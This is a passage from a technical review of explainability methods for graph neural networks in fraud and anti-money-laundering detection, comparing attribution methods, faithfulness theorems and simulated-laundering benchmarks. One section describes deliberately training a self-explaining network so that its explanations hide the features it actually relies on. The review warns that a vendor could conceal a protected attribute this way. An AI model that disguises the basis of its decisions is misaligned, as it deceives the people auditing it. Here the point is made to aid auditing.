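The undergraduate dissertation *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (Hieu, 2023) combines the two methods because GNNExplainer's scores cannot show whether an edge raised or lowered the prediction. Analysts get a GNNExplainer diagram, a bar chart of Shapley values for input fields, and another for edges. The detector is a modified version of eBay's, trained on about 1.5 million simulated payments from J.P. Morgan.

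For one withdrawal marked as fraud, the diagram showed a client making several quick payments to accounts in places such as Gabon shortly beforehand. The link between that client and the withdrawal stood out in the edge chart. Its bar was negative because Hieu measures the effect of an edge's absence, so the most negative edges are those that most supported the fraud prediction. An analyst used to the normal convention, in which positive scores indicate support, would read the chart the wrong way round.

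The chart for input fields is also easy to misread. The time since the previous transaction had a negative value, which Hieu takes to mean that shorter gaps make fraud more likely. But by the dissertation's formula, a negative value means that this transaction's gap lowered its fraud score compared with the gap of a randomly chosen node. The value applies only to this transaction, so it doesn't show whether short gaps are suspicious in general.

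The evidence for the combined display is four worked cases. Hieu admits that the three parts may conflict and leaves the analyst to resolve any conflict. For T's alert, for example, a GNNExplainer diagram could show only one of the two flagged senders while the Shapley chart gave both equal bars. Neither part would be wrong, and knowing about fraud would not help the analyst choose between them.

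### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. For T's first flagged edge it is:

∂score/∂a = 0.8 × (1 − b)

At b = 1 this is 0, and by symmetry the gradient for b is also 0. Gradients therefore miss the same effects that single removals miss, but they take much less computation, because one forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for every edge and field.

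*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) applied three explanation methods to GNNs, including sensitivity analysis, which squares the gradients. Account M's value depends on the average of three neighbours, so the gradient for each neighbour's value is 1/3, and P, Q and R all score 1/9 even though they behave very differently. The score measures how strongly M's value would react to a change in each neighbour, but not how much each one contributed. Multiplying the gradient by the neighbour's value gives the contributions: 0.30 for P, 0.27 for Q and 0.03 for R.

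Guided backpropagation, another of the three, drops negative gradients during the backward pass, so it can miss evidence against an alert. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation, splits the output among the inputs layer by layer and keeps both signs. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, its original rules are equivalent to multiplying gradient by input, up to a scaling factor, so it does not solve the saturation problem either.

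Integrated gradients do solve it in T's case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the method after showing that most existing ones broke at least one of two basic requirements. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula:

IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here x is the actual input and x′ is a baseline chosen by the user. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along that line. If the baseline for T is a graph without edges, both flagged weights rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each falls steadily from 0.8 to 0, so each edge scores 0.4, which is also its Shapley value. The two methods agree here because T's score contains only products of different weights, but they can differ in a real GNN.

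The averaging takes many gradient calculations instead of one, and the result depends on the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. "No payment" is a natural baseline for a payment. A baseline of 0 days would be a poor choice for the age of an account, because a brand-new account would get a score of 0 for its age even if its newness triggered the alert.

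### Attention weights

Some GNNs, including eBay's detector, calculate an attention weight for each incoming edge and use it to weight the neighbour's message. The weights on a node's incoming edges add up to 1. They are tempting to use as edge scores because they require no extra computation.

An attention weight describes only one step of the calculation. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the same edge can appear several times in the calculation of one prediction, so the weights have to be combined along the paths that lead to the target. For example, in a two-round model, account U might give the edge from W a weight of 0.9 in the first round, and the target, T, might give the edge from U a weight of 0.1 in the second. W's data would then reach T by this path with a weight of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

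Nodes also pass their own data on to the next round. If T gives U's edge a weight of 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in the second, and gives its own data a weight of 0.5 in the second, then U affects T both directly in the second round and through the data T carried over from the first. The combined score for U's edge is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. A diagram based on the last round alone would show 0.1, and a simple average of the two rounds would show 0.25.

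Even the combined attention weights leave out what the messages contain. A neighbour with a large weight contributes nothing if its message is zero. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that an edge lowered the score.

### The smallest change that cancels an alert

A counterfactual explanation is a small edit to the input that changes the prediction. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the fewest edge deletions that do this, using the loss:

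loss = L_pred + β × (number of edges deleted)

L_pred rewards a lower probability for the original label and becomes zero once the label changes. The user sets β, the penalty for each deletion. Like GNNExplainer, the method learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge, but it then deletes the edges with weights below 0.5. After each step, it runs the real model on the resulting graph and saves the smallest set of deletions found so far that changes the label. Because each edge is either kept or deleted in this test, a saved set is known to change the label. The user doesn't have to choose the size of the explanation.

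Running time grows with the number of steps and the square of the number of nodes, so twice as many accounts take about four times as long. On three artificial datasets, Lucic and colleagues found counterfactuals for most nodes, with fewer than three deletions on average.

For T, the only minimal answer is to delete both flagged edges. Account M has two equally small answers, because deleting the edge to either P or Q brings its value below the alert level. The explainer returns only one of them, so an investigator could easily conclude that the other account played no part.

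Deleting links cannot explain every loan refusal. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that approves applicants who have an income above 5 and more than three links. Alice is refused because she has an income of 6 but only three links. Deleting a link would make her case worse, so the smallest edit that would get her approved is adding one. The method takes candidate links from research on attacks that fool GNNs, and penalises unrealistic edits, such as a sudden jump in an account's number of links. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) allows changes to node data as well as links.

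Changes to node data may be the most useful kind for a customer. M could bring its value down to the alert level by sending on 10% of its incoming money within a day instead of 20%, without any change in its neighbours' behaviour. But a launderer could use a list of edits that would cancel one alert to avoid the next, and the overlap with attack research suggests that this risk is real.

Counterfactuals tend to describe a pattern incompletely. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* shows this with a molecule in which deleting three edges breaks the harmful structure, although the structure itself is larger. By contrast, a search only for a sufficient subgraph can return edges that aren't needed. The paper's method, CF², looks for the smallest subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary, which for T is the pair of flagged edges.

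### Why correct methods disagree

A mask with a size penalty gives yet another answer for T. One flagged edge is enough to keep the score at 0.9, and the second would only add to the penalty, so the best mask keeps one and drops the other. The loss is the same for either edge, so the random starting values determine which one the mask keeps.

The table compares T's model with the version that needs both flagged senders. Each pair of numbers shows the scores of the two flagged edges.

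| Method | What it measures | Either sender is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Effect of deleting one edge from the full graph | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to one edge in the full graph | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Shapley value | Average effect of adding an edge in random order | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between the empty and full graph | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
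| Mask with a small size penalty | Smallest set of edges that keeps the prediction | 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Counterfactual | Fewest deletions that cancel the alert | delete both | delete either |

Every entry is correct, but the methods disagree because they test the model on different graphs. Removal and gradients use the full graph or graphs close to it, Shapley values cover every graph from empty to full, and the mask is optimized to keep a small graph that still triggers the alert. If each edge added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, removal, gradients and Shapley values would be equal. They differ when the effect of one payment depends on another, as it does in laundering typologies.

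A validator can use the disagreement between removal scores and Shapley values as a quick test of how the edges interact. The Shapley values in both versions add up to 0.8, the total effect of the edges. The removal scores add up to 0 when either sender is enough and to 1.6 when both are needed. A removal total well below the total effect suggests that some edges duplicate each other, so an investigator who sees only one flagged sender in the diagram should look for a second.

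## Mathematical results on what a highlighted subgraph can explain

Some facts about a model cannot be shown by highlighting part of a graph, so a better explainer would not fix every problem with these diagrams. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) formally defines faithfulness and shows that the subgraph explanations of the time fell short of it. Steve Azzolin of the University of Trento and various co-authors have since proved more specific limits in three papers.

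### Scoring sufficiency and necessity

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues turn the tests for sufficiency and necessity into scores:

Suf = exp(−s)

Nec = 1 − exp(−n)

Here, s is the share of random changes outside the highlighted part that alter the predicted label, and n is the share of random changes inside it that do. If s is 10% and n is 80%, Suf is 0.90 and Nec is 0.55. Their harmonic mean, 2 × Suf × Nec / (Suf + Nec), gives a degree of faithfulness of 0.68. Nec is at most 0.63, when every change inside the highlighted part alters the label, although the paper gives its maximum as 1. The highest possible degree of faithfulness is therefore 0.77. Suf never falls below 0.37, so the degree of faithfulness is zero only when Nec is zero.

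Faithfulness scores depend on how the tester changes the graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that for some models and graphs, two sets of allowed changes can give scores at opposite ends of the scale. In one of their experiments, the tester swapped in the background of another graph and deleted random edges, and GSAT scored 78 for sufficiency while another network, LECI, scored 81. When the tester only deleted edges, GSAT scored higher, at 84 to LECI's 82. They conclude that a bank certifying its explanations as faithful must disclose the settings it used.

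Necessity scores can also fail to penalize irrelevant edges. Suppose an explanation highlights two edges and only one matters. Deleting both changes the prediction, and so does deleting them along with eight other irrelevant edges, so the two-edge and ten-edge explanations get the same score. The paper proposes deleting a fixed number of highlighted edges instead. Deleting one at random removes the edge that matters with probability 1/2 for the two-edge explanation and 1/10 for the ten-edge one.

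### The smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction

A trivial explanation is the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the full graph when the model receives nothing else. Azzolin and colleagues introduced the term because, in theory, training self-explaining networks favors these explanations. If GSAT or a similar network always predicts correctly, training can only reduce the penalty on highlighted edges, which is lowest for the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction.

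The proof assumes perfect accuracy, scores that are either fully on or fully off, and a classifier that would also label any fragment of a graph correctly. Trained networks rarely come close to meeting all of these assumptions. Azzolin and colleagues expect the result to hold for many explainers that run after training, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but don't prove it.

They do prove that a trivial explanation can have a degree of faithfulness of zero. Suppose a model flags a group of companies if any two of them have traded, and A, B and C have all traded with one another. The trade between A and B is a trivial explanation because it is enough for the alert. But either of the other two trades is also enough, so no change to the highlighted trade can cancel the alert, and n, Nec and the degree of faithfulness are all zero. An explanation would have to include all three trades to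 score above zero. Account T, with its two flagged senders, is the same kind of case. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not how often a bank would encounter one.

### Prime-implicant explanations

The test for a prime-implicant explanation is harder because the label must stay the same no matter how much of the rest of the graph the tester adds back, and no smaller part of the subgraph may give the same guarantee.

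A second model flags a group only if every company in it has traded with another member. The trade between A and B is still a trivial explanation, because in a graph with only A and B, both companies have traded. It isn't a prime-implicant explanation, because adding C without its trades cancels the alert. Any two of the three trades are a prime-implicant explanation, because together they involve all three companies.

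The two models follow different rules, but whenever both flag a group, any single trade in it is a trivial explanation for both, and there are no others. A validator could study the diagrams for every such group and still not know which model the bank was using. The prime-implicant explanations distinguish the models, because they contain one trade for one model and two for the other.

Trivial explanations work well when the model detects whether a pattern is present. If a model flags any loop of payments, the smallest loop is enough for an alert. Adding other payments can't break that loop, but removing any of its own does. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for such models, every trivial explanation of an alert is also a prime-implicant explanation. Most laundering typologies, including cycles and fan-ins, are defined by the presence of a pattern.

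The theorem has two limits that matter for payment data. First, its proof assumes that a subgraph includes every payment between its accounts, but a diagram based on edge scores can omit some of them. The theorem applies to such diagrams only if the pattern has no condition about missing payments, such as "A paid C and C never paid A back". Second, the theorem covers only alerts. A decision not to raise an alert depends on the whole graph having no loop, which a small subgraph cannot show.

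Prime-implicant explanations take a lot of computation to find and can be very large. Checking one by brute force requires running the model on every combination of the remaining edges, which is impractical even for a small receptive field. For the model that requires every company to have traded, an explanation for a group of 1,000 companies would contain at least 500 trades.

### A model that flags missing salaries

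Suppose a model flags any account that receives no salary. Account K receives a refund, a cash deposit and two payments from friends, but no salary, so the model flags it. Highlighting edges cannot show this reason, because a missing payment has no edge.

The smallest subgraph that keeps the alert is K with no payments. If the software must show at least one edge, any of the four payments will do. The refund alone produces the same alert as the full graph, so its sufficiency is 1. But deleting any or all of the four payments doesn't change the alert, so necessity is zero for every subgraph, including the full graph. Therefore, no diagram of K's existing payments can have a degree of faithfulness above zero.

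The prime-implicant explanation is K alone. It correctly shows that the four payments did not affect the prediction, but it would be the same for a model that flags accounts without a pension, or one that flags every account.

An explainer would still return scores for the four payments. With GNNExplainer, their order would depend on the random starting values, because the prediction gives no reason to rank one payment above another. An investigator who saw the refund at the top could waste time looking into it. A real GNN would follow the salary rule less strictly, and each payment might shift its output slightly. The scores would then reflect those small shifts and still leave out the salary.

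Azzolin and colleagues give an abstract version of this problem. In the trading example, suppose A and B have traded but C has not, so the second model clears the group. Any company on its own has no trades, so A is as valid a trivial explanation as C, the company a user would expect to see as the reason.

The table compares the cases.

| The model flags | Data | Trivial explanation | Prime-implicant explanation | Faithfulness of the trivial explanation |
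|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any loop of payments | One loop | The loop | The loop | 0.77 |
| Any loop of payments | Separate loops of 3 and 5 payments | The loop of 3 | Either loop | 0 |
| Groups in which every company has traded with another member | Three companies that have all traded with one another | Any one trade | Any two trades | 0 |
| Accounts that receive no salary | Four other payments | The account alone | The account alone | 0 |

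Some methods from earlier sections could find the missing salary. A counterfactual explainer that can add edges would show that adding a salary payment cancels the alert. A feature score could also reveal the missing salary if the account's data included a salary income field and the explainer could score fields whose value is zero.

### Why a perfectly faithful diagram shows everything

Requiring perfect faithfulness can make an explanation useless to a validator. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output (sufficiency) and every change inside it does. They prove that for injective GNNs, which always represent different neighbourhoods differently, only the full receptive field meets this standard. Every payment in the receptive field affects the probability, so an explanation that omits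 one is not sufficient. The strictly faithful explanation would therefore be the same whatever the model had learned.

In the proof, the tester can delete parts of the graph but not add any, and any shift in probability counts, however small. The proof doesn't cover GNNs that average their neighbours' values, like the model for account M, because an average ignores the number of neighbours. It also doesn't rule out an explanation that is much smaller than the receptive field and nearly faithful, which is a more sensible goal for a bank.

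### Self-explaining networks that highlight a code

The theorem about trivial explanations assumed a classifier that labels every fragment correctly. Without that assumption, the unfaithful built-in scores mentioned earlier are possible. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain*, by Azzolin and colleagues, gives an example in which every graph has red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor sees the whole graph, so it can compare the counts and then highlight the violet node for "yes" or the green one for "no". The classifier only has to translate the colour into an answer. Every prediction is correct, but the highlighted subgraph never includes a red or blue node.

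In a bank, the two uninformative nodes could be the tax office and the electricity company, if every customer's graph contained both.

In the proof for GSAT, the penalty for wrong predictions is zero, so only the highlighted nodes add to the loss, at β × log(1/r) each. The network has to highlight at least one node, so highlighting exactly one gives the lowest possible loss, and an informative explanation cannot do better. The proof assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that scores are either 1 or the default r, and that the uninformative nodes appear in every graph. A second theorem extends the result to small subgraphs that appear in only some of the graphs. Both theorems show that these solutions exist, but not that training will find them.

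This problem sometimes appeared in experiments that trained several networks in the normal way, with settings that favoured small explanations. SMGNN, a simple self-explaining network, classified images of handwritten digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. GSAT highlighted the digits themselves. On short texts, GSAT also avoided the problem, but less helpfully, because it highlighted every word.

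A developer can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. The team added coloured patches to the digit images, with a different colour for each digit, and trained GSAT to highlight only the digit. The model reached 99.9% accuracy, and its explanations looked as a person would expect. When the team swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 3.4%, so the model had relied heavily on patches that its explanations left out. This method requires control over training, which the vendor of a finished model has, so a vendor could hide the use of a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, in the same way.

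Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already found limitations in both self-explainable networks and the measures used to test them, in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*. According to *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, those results suggested that the classifiers in popular networks were more faithful to random subgraphs than to the networks' own explanations.

One cause is that information from low-scoring nodes can still affect the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the design of several networks. When the last step, which summarises the graph, used only the highlighted part, faithfulness improved in 10 of 15 comparisons on data where a small explanation made sense. Forcing low scores to exactly zero was riskier. It helped one network, RAGE, on most datasets, but it cut the accuracy of another, GSAT, from 92% to 53% on one artificial dataset.

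Azzolin and colleagues also propose an audit called the extension sufficiency test. The tester keeps the highlighted part, adds back random pieces of the rest and rejects the explanation if the prediction changes in any of 50 attempts. If the test tried every combination, it would accept all prime-implicant explanations and reject any trivial explanation that isn't one. But it would also accept the refund as an explanation for K's alert, because no combination of K's existing payments includes a salary.

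### Adding rules and class-level explanations

Some patterns are easier to state as a rule than to show as a subgraph. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose a dual-channel GNN, which combines a self-explaining network with a simple rule. The rule sums each data field over all nodes and weights each total. A small network then combines the two outputs and learns how much to use each.

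On a task that required both a loop and at least two red nodes, the dual-channel networks used both channels and reached 100% accuracy. Removing either channel lowered accuracy to 50–60%. When the task was to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, the networks used only the rule channel. On five real datasets, their performance was within two points of that of plain self-explaining networks, which lack the extra channel.

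For account K, a rule with a negative weight on salary income would give the reason directly, if the data included that field. However, the published design adds up fields over the whole graph, and K's friends may well receive salaries, so the bank would have to change the design to apply the rule only to K's own data. No theorem guarantees that training would put the salary condition in the rule instead of leaving it to the GNN.

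Class-level explanations describe the patterns a model generally uses to predict a class. Pooling the diagrams from many alerts is not enough to produce a good one, because the two trading models would still have identical collections of diagrams for all the groups on which they agree. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a network called GraphOracle, which compares each input graph with a set of small subgraphs and learns a weight for each subgraph in each class. A missing salary could show up in these weights, because a subgraph with a salary payment would have a high weight for "no alert".

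Liu and colleagues also tested two older networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, which learn typical subgraphs for each class. Masking the subgraphs these networks identified as most important changed the predictions too little for those subgraphs to count as faithful class-level explanations. A bank should therefore run a similar masking test before relying on a list of typical fraud patterns from such a model.

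*GnnXemplar* (2025) describes each class in a short text, and participants in its user study compared these texts with subgraph pictures. A text can include a condition such as "receives no salary", but the text describes a whole class of accounts, so an investigator would still have to check whether it fits the account behind an alert.

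## Experiments with laundering patterns planted in the data

The theorems on trivial and misleading explanations show what can go wrong, but not how often. To measure how often, researchers need cases where they know the right explanation in advance. They plant a pattern, such as a loop of payments, in artificial data, label it as laundering and train a GNN to detect it. Then they run an explainer on the GNN's predictions and check whether the highest scores fall on the planted pattern.

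Real bank data seldom allows such a check. Altman and colleagues point out that much laundering goes undetected, so even a bank that shared its records could not list every payment in every scheme. Simulated data can include a complete list because the simulator created the payments.

### Houses and loops

The first benchmarks used synthetic graphs unrelated to finance. BA-Shapes, introduced with GNNExplainer, is a randomly generated network with small five-node "houses" attached. The GNN must predict whether a node belongs to a house and where in the house it sits, and the correct explanation is the set of edges that form the house. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node loops to a tree in the same way.

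Researchers usually report an AUC, which here is the chance that a random edge from the planted pattern scores higher than a random edge from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured AUCs of 0.925 for GNNExplainer and 0.963 for PGExplainer on BA-Shapes, and 0.948 and 0.987 on Tree-Cycles.

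These high scores are easier to get than they seem. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues found that personalized PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks. This method ranks nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the target would visit them. It never runs the GNN, so its ranking can't reflect anything the GNN learned. It probably does well because the planted pattern surrounds the target, so nearby edges are likely to belong to the pattern.

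Accuracy, the share of edges correctly classified as inside or outside the pattern, is an even weaker measure. If the receptive field has 1,000 edges and the pattern has five, an explainer that highlights five wrong edges is still 99% accurate, but its precision, the share of highlighted edges that belong to the pattern, is zero.

### When the model used something else

Faber and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole design in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The researcher creates the labels from the planted pattern, but the GNN may have learned to predict them from something else. An explanation that is faithful to the model would then miss the pattern and fail the test.

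*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises why a correct explanation of a GNN's prediction may not match the planted pattern. Part of the pattern may be enough for the GNN's prediction, making the rest redundant. The GNN may treat one class as the default and detect only evidence of the other. It may also be badly trained, so that no explainer could find the pattern in its calculations. Conversely, a trivial rule such as "highlight the nearest neighbours" can score well without any connection to the model.

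Either of the two flagged senders is enough to trigger the alert on account T, so the evidence is redundant. If a benchmark counts both senders as the correct answer, an explainer that shows only one of them finds half of it.

*DT+GNN* (2022) shows the problem in a GNN that makes its decisions with decision trees, so a person can follow every step. On graphs that contained either a house or a cycle, the network learned to recognise houses and classified everything else as a cycle. Its explanations for houses matched the planted answer, but its explanations for cycles did not, because no rule tested for a cycle. On Tree-Cycles, it found nodes with exactly two links and then looked for nodes next to them, which is enough to solve the task without tracing a complete loop.

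A laundering detector could take the same shortcut. If simulated launderers in a loop tend to have one incoming and one outgoing payment each, the GNN can flag them from those counts alone, and a diagram of the full loop would misrepresent how it made the prediction.

Newer benchmarks make it more likely that a GNN uses the intended pattern. Tortorella (2025) automates the search for small subgraphs that separate the classes in existing datasets, and selects ones that a GNN can learn. Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* introduces the ShapeGGen generator, which is designed to avoid the known pitfalls. With either method, the GNN may still learn a different pattern.

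In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing whether an explainer highlights what the model uses. They start with nodes that the GNN classifies wrongly and add links, called decoys, from each one to training nodes with the same true label. Then they retrain the GNN and keep the nodes that it now classifies correctly. Their changed predictions are evidence that the model uses the decoys, so an explainer should highlight those links.

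A bank could repeat this test on its own data by adding payments between known launderers and launderers its model had missed, then retraining the model. It would also need to retrain a second copy without the added payments, because retraining alone can change some predictions.

### Five million simulated payments

*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on laundering data. The test used a public file from the simulator of Altman's team, with 5,078,345 transactions, 5,177 of them laundering, among 518,573 accounts over 18 days. Removing payments from an account to itself left a graph of about 4.5 million edges.

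The experiments used three GNNs trained to classify single payments, all with attention weights. The smallest, BASE, has two rounds of message passing. BASE-Large has three rounds and represents each account with a longer list of numbers. IMPROVED is the same size as BASE-Large, but it passes messages both with and against the direction of payment. It also updates its representation of each payment in every round and assigns a number to each payment at an account.

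To test the explanations, they took laundering payments from the last part of the data, five for each typology. The simulator's records show which other payments belong to the same scheme, which they call a ring whatever its shape. They ranked the payments in the receptive field by GNNExplainer's scores, kept as many as the ring contains and measured the overlap:

Jaccard = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

S is the set of highlighted payments and G is the set of ring payments within reach. If each set has ten payments and four are in both, precision and recall (the share of the ring that the explainer found) are both 40%. The Jaccard overlap is 4 / 16 = 25%, since the two sets contain 16 distinct payments.

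For comparison, they also ranked the same payments by attention weight and picked payments at random. With IMPROVED, the mean overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention and 1.0% for random choice. The comparison with attention is more informative than the abstract's comparison with random choice, because a bank using this kind of model already has the attention weights.

The averages hide large differences between typologies. These are the results for IMPROVED:

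| Typology | Share of ring within reach | GNNExplainer overlap | Attention overlap | Random choice overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Random" pattern | 54% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Fan-in | 100% | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Scatter-gather | 100% | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Cycle | 88% | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Fan-out | 100% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Gather-scatter | 100% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Stack | 24% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
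| Bipartite | 0% | not scored | not scored | not scored |

With all three models, attention beat GNNExplainer on gather-scatter but did worse than random choice on scatter-gather. More than half of attention's total comes from the five payments in the "random" pattern. Without that pattern, the averages would be 16.9% for GNNExplainer and 5.8% for attention.

Precision is easier for an investigator to interpret than overlap. Even with the best of the three models, an average of 31% of the payments that GNNExplainer highlighted belonged to the ring, across the seven typologies with scores in the table. About two in three highlighted payments were therefore not part of it.

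### Payments out of reach

No explainer can recover payments outside the receptive field, so Shahbazi and colleagues scored each explanation only against the part of the ring inside it and reported the coverage separately. This is fair to the explainer, but it makes the diagram look more complete than it is. The 48% for the "random" pattern measures overlap with only about half of the ring, and the investigator would still have to find the other half.

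They attribute the poor result for stacks to the limited depth of the model, but depth may not be the only cause. If A pays X and B pays Y in a bipartite pattern, the two payments belong to the same scheme but share no account. No chain of ring payments connects them, so further rounds of message passing would reach B's payment only through unrelated transactions, if at all. A stack can likewise consist of separate chains. If the simulator built the rings this way, a deeper GNN would not fix the diagram.

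The coverage figures are also hard to reconcile with the models, because they are identical for the two-round and three-round models in every typology. This includes cycles, where a third round should normally reach more of a long loop. Perhaps the test used the same neighbourhood for all three models.

The direction of messages causes a more serious problem. In BASE and BASE-Large, an account receives messages only from accounts that paid it. Suppose A pays B, C and D in a fan-out, and the model classifies the payment to B using its representations of A and B and the data on that payment. The payment from A to C changes only C's representation, so it can't affect the result unless money flows on from C to A or B. Yet the reported coverage for fan-outs is 100% for these models too, and GNNExplainer's overlap is 9.7% for BASE and 12.3% for BASE-Large. Except where money flowed back, the model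 could not have used the matching payments.

### How far to trust the 21.4%

Each comparison rests on 35 payments, five from each of the seven typologies that could be scored. That is enough to establish that GNNExplainer beats random choice, and the test statistic for IMPROVED implies that it did so in all 35 cases (p = 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹). Its advantage over attention is also statistically significant (p = 0.0003). But five payments per typology are too few to rank the typologies, and a different sample could easily reverse the order of cycles and fan-outs.

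Random choice is also a weak baseline. In a fan-in, every other payment in the ring goes to the same account as the payment being explained, so a rule that lists payments into that account would find many of them. PageRank's success on the toy graphs suggests that such a rule could be hard to beat, but the study doesn't include one.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. Where the whole ring is within reach and the explainer keeps as many payments as the ring contains, S and G are the same size, so precision and recall must be equal. Yet for fan-ins with IMPROVED, precision is 49.1% and recall is 50.8%. Counting the payment under study as part of the ring size would make S larger than G, which could explain the higher recall. It can't explain the results for scatter-gather, where precision is higher, at 33.8% against 32.6%. For stacks, the overlap of 4.09% exceeds the precision of 3.71%.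 This is impossible because the Jaccard formula divides the same number of matches by the union of S and G, which is at least as large as S. The discrepancies are small compared with the gap between 21.4% and 1.0%, but they make the exact figures unreliable.

The detection results are less reliable. IMPROVED's reported precision of 63.77% and recall of 69.94% give an F1 score of 66.7, but the study reports 68.42. Its precision is also 17.4 points below XGBoost's in the study's text but 17.4 points above it in the table. The experiment needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the claim that IMPROVED detects laundering better than the other models.

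Even perfect overlap scores would not answer Faber's objection. Shahbazi and colleagues call the overlap "faithfulness" and conclude that the predictions rest on genuine relationships between accounts, but it measures how well an explanation matches the planted laundering pattern, not how the model reached its prediction. The GNNs also receive 14 data fields for each account, including its numbers of incoming and outgoing payments, and 11 for each payment, including the amount and the payment format. A model could recognise a fan-out from the payer's count of outgoing payments without using the other edges. A faithful explanation would then give those edges low scores and match the planted pattern poorly.

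For the same reason, attention's low overlap doesn't prove that attention weights are unfaithful. They may correctly reflect a model that relies little on the ring. GNNExplainer's mean overlap rises from 11.5% with BASE to 14.0% with BASE-Large and 21.4% with IMPROVED, although the explainer is the same each time. The score therefore depends on both the model and the explainer, and the test can't separate their effects.

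The study also doesn't report whether the models had flagged the 35 payments. If a model had classified one of them as legitimate, there would be no reason to expect an explanation of that prediction to highlight the ring.

A list in which about a third of the payments belong to the scheme is still far more useful to an investigator than a random list from the same neighbourhood, but a validator learns much less from it.

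### Neighbours' labels in a simulated Swedish network

A second test on simulated bank data concerns accounts instead of payments. For *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Pousette and Rosendal (2024) used a simulator that AI Sweden developed with Swedbank and Handelsbanken from IBM's AMLSim. The simulated data imitates a year of transfers on Swish, a Swedish payment service, with 100,000 accounts and about 1.7 million transactions. Pousette and Rosendal made three versions of the data, in which 25%, 5% and 1% of the accounts were used for laundering.

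Their GNN has one round of message passing, so only direct neighbours can affect a prediction. For each account the GNN flagged, they ran GraphSVX, which approximates Shapley values, and checked whether the neighbours with high scores were also launderers. Among neighbours with a score above zero, the share of launderers was over 80% in the first version, about 60% in the second and about 40% in the third. This share generally rose with the score. In the hardest version, it reached about 50% at a score of 0.6 and rose steeply above that, though few neighbours scored that high.

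The 40% should be compared with the share of launderers among all neighbours of flagged accounts, which the thesis doesn't give. The 1% share among all accounts is too low a baseline, because launderers in a planted pattern pay each other, so the neighbours of a flagged account are much more likely to be launderers than the average customer. If the share among all neighbours were 35%, GraphSVX would add very little. The rise in the share of launderers with the score is better evidence, because it compares neighbours with each other, and it supports the suggestion that investigators should look at the highest-scoring neighbours first.

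Like the ring overlap, this test compares scores with the crime and not with the model's calculation.

Pousette and Rosendal also tried to establish which input fields should matter. They ran the simulation again without any laundering, compared each account's 31 fields in the two versions, and took the fields that differed most as the expected answer. The simulator makes this comparison possible, whereas a bank cannot observe what its launderers would have done as honest customers.

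The results were inconclusive. The three explainers were GraphSVX, SHAP (another approximation of Shapley values) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. By one measure of the differences, between 36% and 52% of the fields in their top tens matched the expected top ten, depending on the explainer and the dataset, compared with 32% for ten fields picked at random. LIME wrongly gave 8–9% of its top-ten places to fields that laundering had not changed at all, while the figure for the other two was close to zero.

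Pousette and Rosendal say they can't tell whether the explainers or the expected answers are at fault. Their method measures how laundering changed the data, but a GNN may use only some of those changes. It also treats each field separately, while a GNN can use a combination of fields that look normal individually.

In the thesis's hardest dataset, the GNN found 104 of the 112 accounts in bipartite patterns and 103 of the 111 in stacks, but only 23 of the 164 in cycles. The poor result for cycles makes sense because one round of message passing can't follow a loop. A stack also extends beyond an account's direct neighbours, yet the GNN found almost all the members, so it must have relied on their own data and their direct neighbours. An explainer that highlighted the complete stack for one of those alerts would therefore misrepresent what the model used, even though it showed the laundering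 scheme correctly.

### Payments without arrows

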